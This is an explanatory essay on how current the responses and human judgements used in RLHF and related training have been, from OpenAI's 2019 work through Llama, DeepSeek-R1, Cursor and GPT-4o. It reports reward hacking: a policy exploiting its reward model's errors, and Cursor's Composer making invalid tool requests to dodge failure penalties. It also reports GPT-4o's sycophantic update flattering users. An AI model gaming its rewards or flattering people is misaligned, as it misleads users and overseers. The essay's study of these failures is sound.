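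The software was also hard to run and debug, because a fault in labelling, reward modelling or PPO stopped all three. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by collecting labels, training a reward model, freezing it, running PPO, and then collecting labels on the new policy's responses.

### The move to batches

OpenAI began collecting labels in batches the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent annotators large batches of paired summaries and retrained their models on all the labels gathered so far. The summaries came from the current policy, the initial policy, the people who wrote the Reddit posts, and various simpler systems. The paper calls this entirely offline, but "offline" describes only how the labels were collected. PPO still generated new summaries throughout training, and the researchers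 collected new labels with each batch.

Slower collection left time to train the annotators, who then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The supervised model learned from human-written summaries without the preference labels, so this gap shows that the feedback was valuable but doesn't show whether it had to be recent. Summary length also accounts for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

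Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions and to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The resulting InstructGPT models became the standard example of RLHF. They note that a developer can keep repeating the cycle of labelling and training, but that most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies. The rollouts were on-policy, but the reward model was trained mostly on judgements of other models' responses.

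This was enough for a large improvement. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples of good answers in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test how much more the model would have improved with newer comparisons.

### Ageing reward models

A frozen reward model becomes less useful as the policy improves. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model can be badly calibrated at the high end of the scale because it was trained on the initial model's responses, which tend to be poor. In the egg example, it learns from early pairs that a response with cooking times is better than an evasive one. After the policy has trained for a while, nearly every response gives cooking times, and people would choose between them on finer points that the old labels barely cover, such as whether the times suit large eggs.

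Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to models with 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. The table shows the three stages of data collection for helpfulness and the final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from each stage.

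| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several responses (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Accuracy fell because good responses are harder to tell apart. The drop alone doesn't show that the reward model was out of date, since it had trained on data from all three stages. Comparing its scores with people's choices gives better evidence. A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, but as RLHF continued, the crowdworkers' preferences no longer matched such predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses.

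They also split the labels in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy's responses similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model.

To fix this, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy about once a week. RLHF tends to make a model's responses more alike, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied. They call this "iterated online" training, though they acknowledge the usage is unusual because each iteration trains a new model instead of continuing with the old one.

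Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only responses from the starting model, and the other used an equal mixture from the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is the best evidence from a developer that renewing human labels helps, because the number of labels was the same and people judged the result. The experiment doesn't show how much the weekly updates contributed, since another third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling. The crowdworkers had probably also become better at the task by the time they labelled the newer data.

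Even in this project, fewer than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons involved the weekly RLHF models. *RLHF Deciphered* describes repeating the whole cycle as effective but slow and expensive.

### A supervised model mistaken for RLHF

Developers sometimes train their products with a different method from the one they published. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default in its API, the service through which other companies use its models. It described RLHF as the core technique, but said in a footnote that the deployed versions used the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe later.

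In November 2022, a researcher known as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay about OpenAI's text-davinci-002 based on work done at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Mode collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs. The essay described how the model's answers had become strangely uniform. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, for example, it strongly favoured 97. The essay's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF.

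In a correction now at the start of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reports hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI didn't use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalls discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

OpenAI then settled the matter by publishing an index of its models. According to a comment below the update, which summarises the index's entry for text-davinci-002, OpenAI trained that model with FeedME, which is SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model responses that annotators had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports the same training method for each model and refers readers to the index.

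The correction doesn't entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. When asked which models had written the highly rated responses, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, said they came from "a mix of previously trained models". If OpenAI had trained some of those models with RLHF, a model fine-tuned on their responses could have picked up their habits. A model whose final training stage is supervised can therefore still show the effects of reinforcement learning used on earlier models.

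A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. On the original random-number prompt, only text-davinci-002 favoured 97. Across several other prompts, neither model's outputs were consistently more varied. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary SFT usually lacks, may preserve variety.

One commenter disagreed, having found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than its predecessor's. The commenter pointed out that this kind of uniformity can be absent from next-token measurements. A model might phrase each sentence in many ways and still end every story with a wedding. The two observations are compatible because one concerns single tokens and the other whole texts.

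Uniform answers aren't a reliable sign of RLHF, because SFT on selected responses can also narrow a model's output, as it did in the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues. The two methods may still produce different models. People who used both davinci models noticed clear differences, but the models may also have differed in their data, and outsiders couldn't tell which differences came from PPO. They learned the training method only when OpenAI disclosed it.

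### Repeated rounds

Meta combined supervised training and PPO in Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a roughly weekly cycle in which crowdworkers compared responses from the latest models. Meta also kept 1.5 million publicly available comparisons in the training data throughout, so the reward models trained on both new and much older labels.

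According to Meta's report on Llama 2, the early versions used only rejection-sampling SFT, and Meta later applied PPO to the resulting model. The largest model wrote the responses for this SFT, so the data was off-policy for the smaller models trained on it. At first, each version was trained only on responses from the version before it. By the third version, this had made the model worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, so Meta brought back the best responses from earlier versions.

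Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of training, each with SFT followed by DPO. In each round, annotators compared responses from the best models of earlier rounds. Meta used all the preference data to train the reward model, which selected responses for SFT, but mainly the newest batches for DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better, especially at following exact instructions.

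Repeated offline rounds approximate online training because resampling responses at the start of each round limits their age. In a run of 6,000 updates, responses sampled only from the starting model would be 5,999 updates old by the last update, whereas six equal rounds keep the age below 1,000. In the theory of iterative DPO, most of the benefit of resampling came in the first two rounds, so a developer may need only a few rounds.

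Collecting new human labels each round also keeps human judgements up to date with the model, which PPO with a frozen reward model doesn't do. InstructGPT trained on its own fresh rollouts, but the labels used to train its reward model were mostly for outputs from supervised models. People had directly judged the responses Llama 3 trained on, although those came from an earlier round. Llama 3's "offline" method was therefore arguably closer to the ideal of current human judgement than InstructGPT's "on-policy" one.

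The approximation still fails if the policy changes too much within a round. Another difficulty is that two responses from the same policy may be so similar that the model learns little from the label. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* therefore analyses a method that maintains two policies and balances exploration against using what is already known. Meta did something similar for Llama 3 by taking the two responses in each pair from different models.

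### Fresher responses, fewer human judgements

In the recipes that open developers have published since late 2024, people judge fewer of the responses. For the DPO stage of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI collected responses from its own SFT model and many other models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them. For Olmo 3, the institute used no judge and always treated the response from the larger of two Qwen models as the better one.

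DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, R1, with GRPO on fresh rollouts and relied mainly on rules to check the answers. For helpfulness, it used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged. In the final stage, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. Keeping this training short is a simple way to deal with a reward model that becomes unreliable, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from preferences.

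Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a final reinforcement learning stage that covers more than 20 kinds of task. The rewards come from rules, from a language model that compares responses with a reference answer, and from a reward model trained on human preferences. The smaller Qwen3 models mostly skip this process and learn from the larger ones, first by imitation and then by on-policy distillation.

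To train Kimi K2, from the same year, Moonshot AI had the model judge its own responses to open-ended prompts against written criteria. Moonshot kept updating the judge with rollouts from tasks that have checkable answers. This addresses the ageing problem more directly than a frozen reward model does. But training a judge on mathematics or programming may not help it much in predicting which story or advice people would prefer.

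All these developers use fresh rollouts at some stage, but any human labels they have are usually collected in advance. Apertus 1.5, the Swiss model family from 2026, also used fresh rollouts in its online DPO, with a language model judging them.

### Learning from users as they work

A company with many users can collect human reactions to its current model without paying annotators. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

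They give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones. Cursor doesn't need a reward model to predict what users would choose, because users respond to every suggestion they see.

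To keep its data on-policy, Cursor has to release the new version of its model to users after each update and collect data again. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, or roughly 25 to 33 million requests at 400 million requests a day. The data can be hours old and still be almost exactly on-policy, because the model changes only once per cycle.

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. If users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Cursor compared the new model with the previous one, not with a model trained on older data, so the result doesn't isolate the value of training on fresh data.

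By 2026, Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version about every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. A trial with users found modest gains, measured in real work rather than by an AI judge: the measure of how often Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

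Jackson and colleagues say that short cycles keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy, and that off-policy training would make over-optimisation more likely. Composer still exploited its rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems by changing the rewards.

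Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be caught when real users are involved. Real users are only a partial safeguard, though, because in both cases they could have been dissatisfied without the reward reflecting it. The fault was in how Cursor calculated the reward from their behaviour.

Live feedback also only supplements Composer's main training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further pretraining of an open model, Kimi K2.5, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the Cursor editor. Cursor attributes the improvements in the next version, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods.

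### User ratings and GPT-4o's sycophancy

ChatGPT has far more users than Cursor. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million a week in April 2025. That month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

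OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's new responses. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who had led the InstructGPT project with Leike, said this was the first time OpenAI had used such ratings as an additional reward.

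Adding a second reward signal can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal from user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training on fresh rollouts would make flattery more likely.

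OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. More recent ratings from the same users would probably not have prevented the problem, since people can approve of an answer that doesn't serve them well.

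OpenAI's account suggests that the responses in training were on-policy, or close to it, but the ratings almost certainly weren't. Most users could rate only the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had already released, so OpenAI must have used some model or rule to score the new policy's responses based on those past ratings. Cursor avoids this step by releasing each new version to users before the next update.

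### What remains undisclosed

The table compares how current the responses and the judgements were in each system.

| System | Who wrote the judged responses | Source and age of the judgements | Reward model retrained | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 (online version) | Original model, then the current policy | Annotators, before and during the run | 19 times in one run | PPO |
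| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Current and initial policies, people, simpler systems | Annotators, all batches so far | Between large batches | PPO |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Mostly supervised models, some PPO models | Annotators, before PPO | Schedule not given | PPO |
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | People and a mix of earlier models | Annotators, before training | None needed | SFT |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Starting model, best-of-16 samples, recent RLHF models | Crowdworkers, some labels about a week old, most older | About weekly | PPO |
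| Llama 2, 2023 | Recent Llama 2 models, plus public data | Annotators, weekly batches plus older labels | As new batches arrived | Rejection-sampling SFT, later PPO |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Best models from earlier rounds | Annotators, mainly the latest batches for DPO | Every round | SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Its own SFT model and many others | GPT-4o, before training | None needed for DPO | DPO, then PPO with checkable answers |
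| Olmo 3, 2025 | Two Qwen models | None, since the larger model always wins | None needed for DPO | DPO, then modified GRPO |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Language models | DeepSeek-V3, before training | Frozen, used for the last 400 updates | GRPO |
| Qwen3, 2025 | Not disclosed | People, age not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | Current policy | The model itself, during training | Judge updated throughout | Reinforcement learning |
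| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Earlier versions, for user ratings | Users, age not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning |
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | Current released model | Users, up to about 2 hours old | None needed | Policy gradient |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | Current released model | Users, about 5 hours old | Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning |

Only Cursor's systems use current human reactions to the current model throughout training, and those reactions are simpler than a considered comparison of two answers. OpenAI's 2019 experiment is the next closest to this approach. In most of the other systems, "on-policy" applies only to the rollouts, if at all.

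OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode unusually openly, but it didn't say which algorithm it used, how much weight each reward signal had, how old the ratings were or how often it retrains its reward models. Anthropic and Google have also published little of this about their recent models, and Anthropic's 2022 paper is still far more specific than most later accounts from closed laboratories. When a company reports using RLHF, outsiders can't check whether people judge its current model's responses or the company relies on a reward model trained on judgements of earlier models' responses, unless they know when the labels were collected and which model wrote each response.
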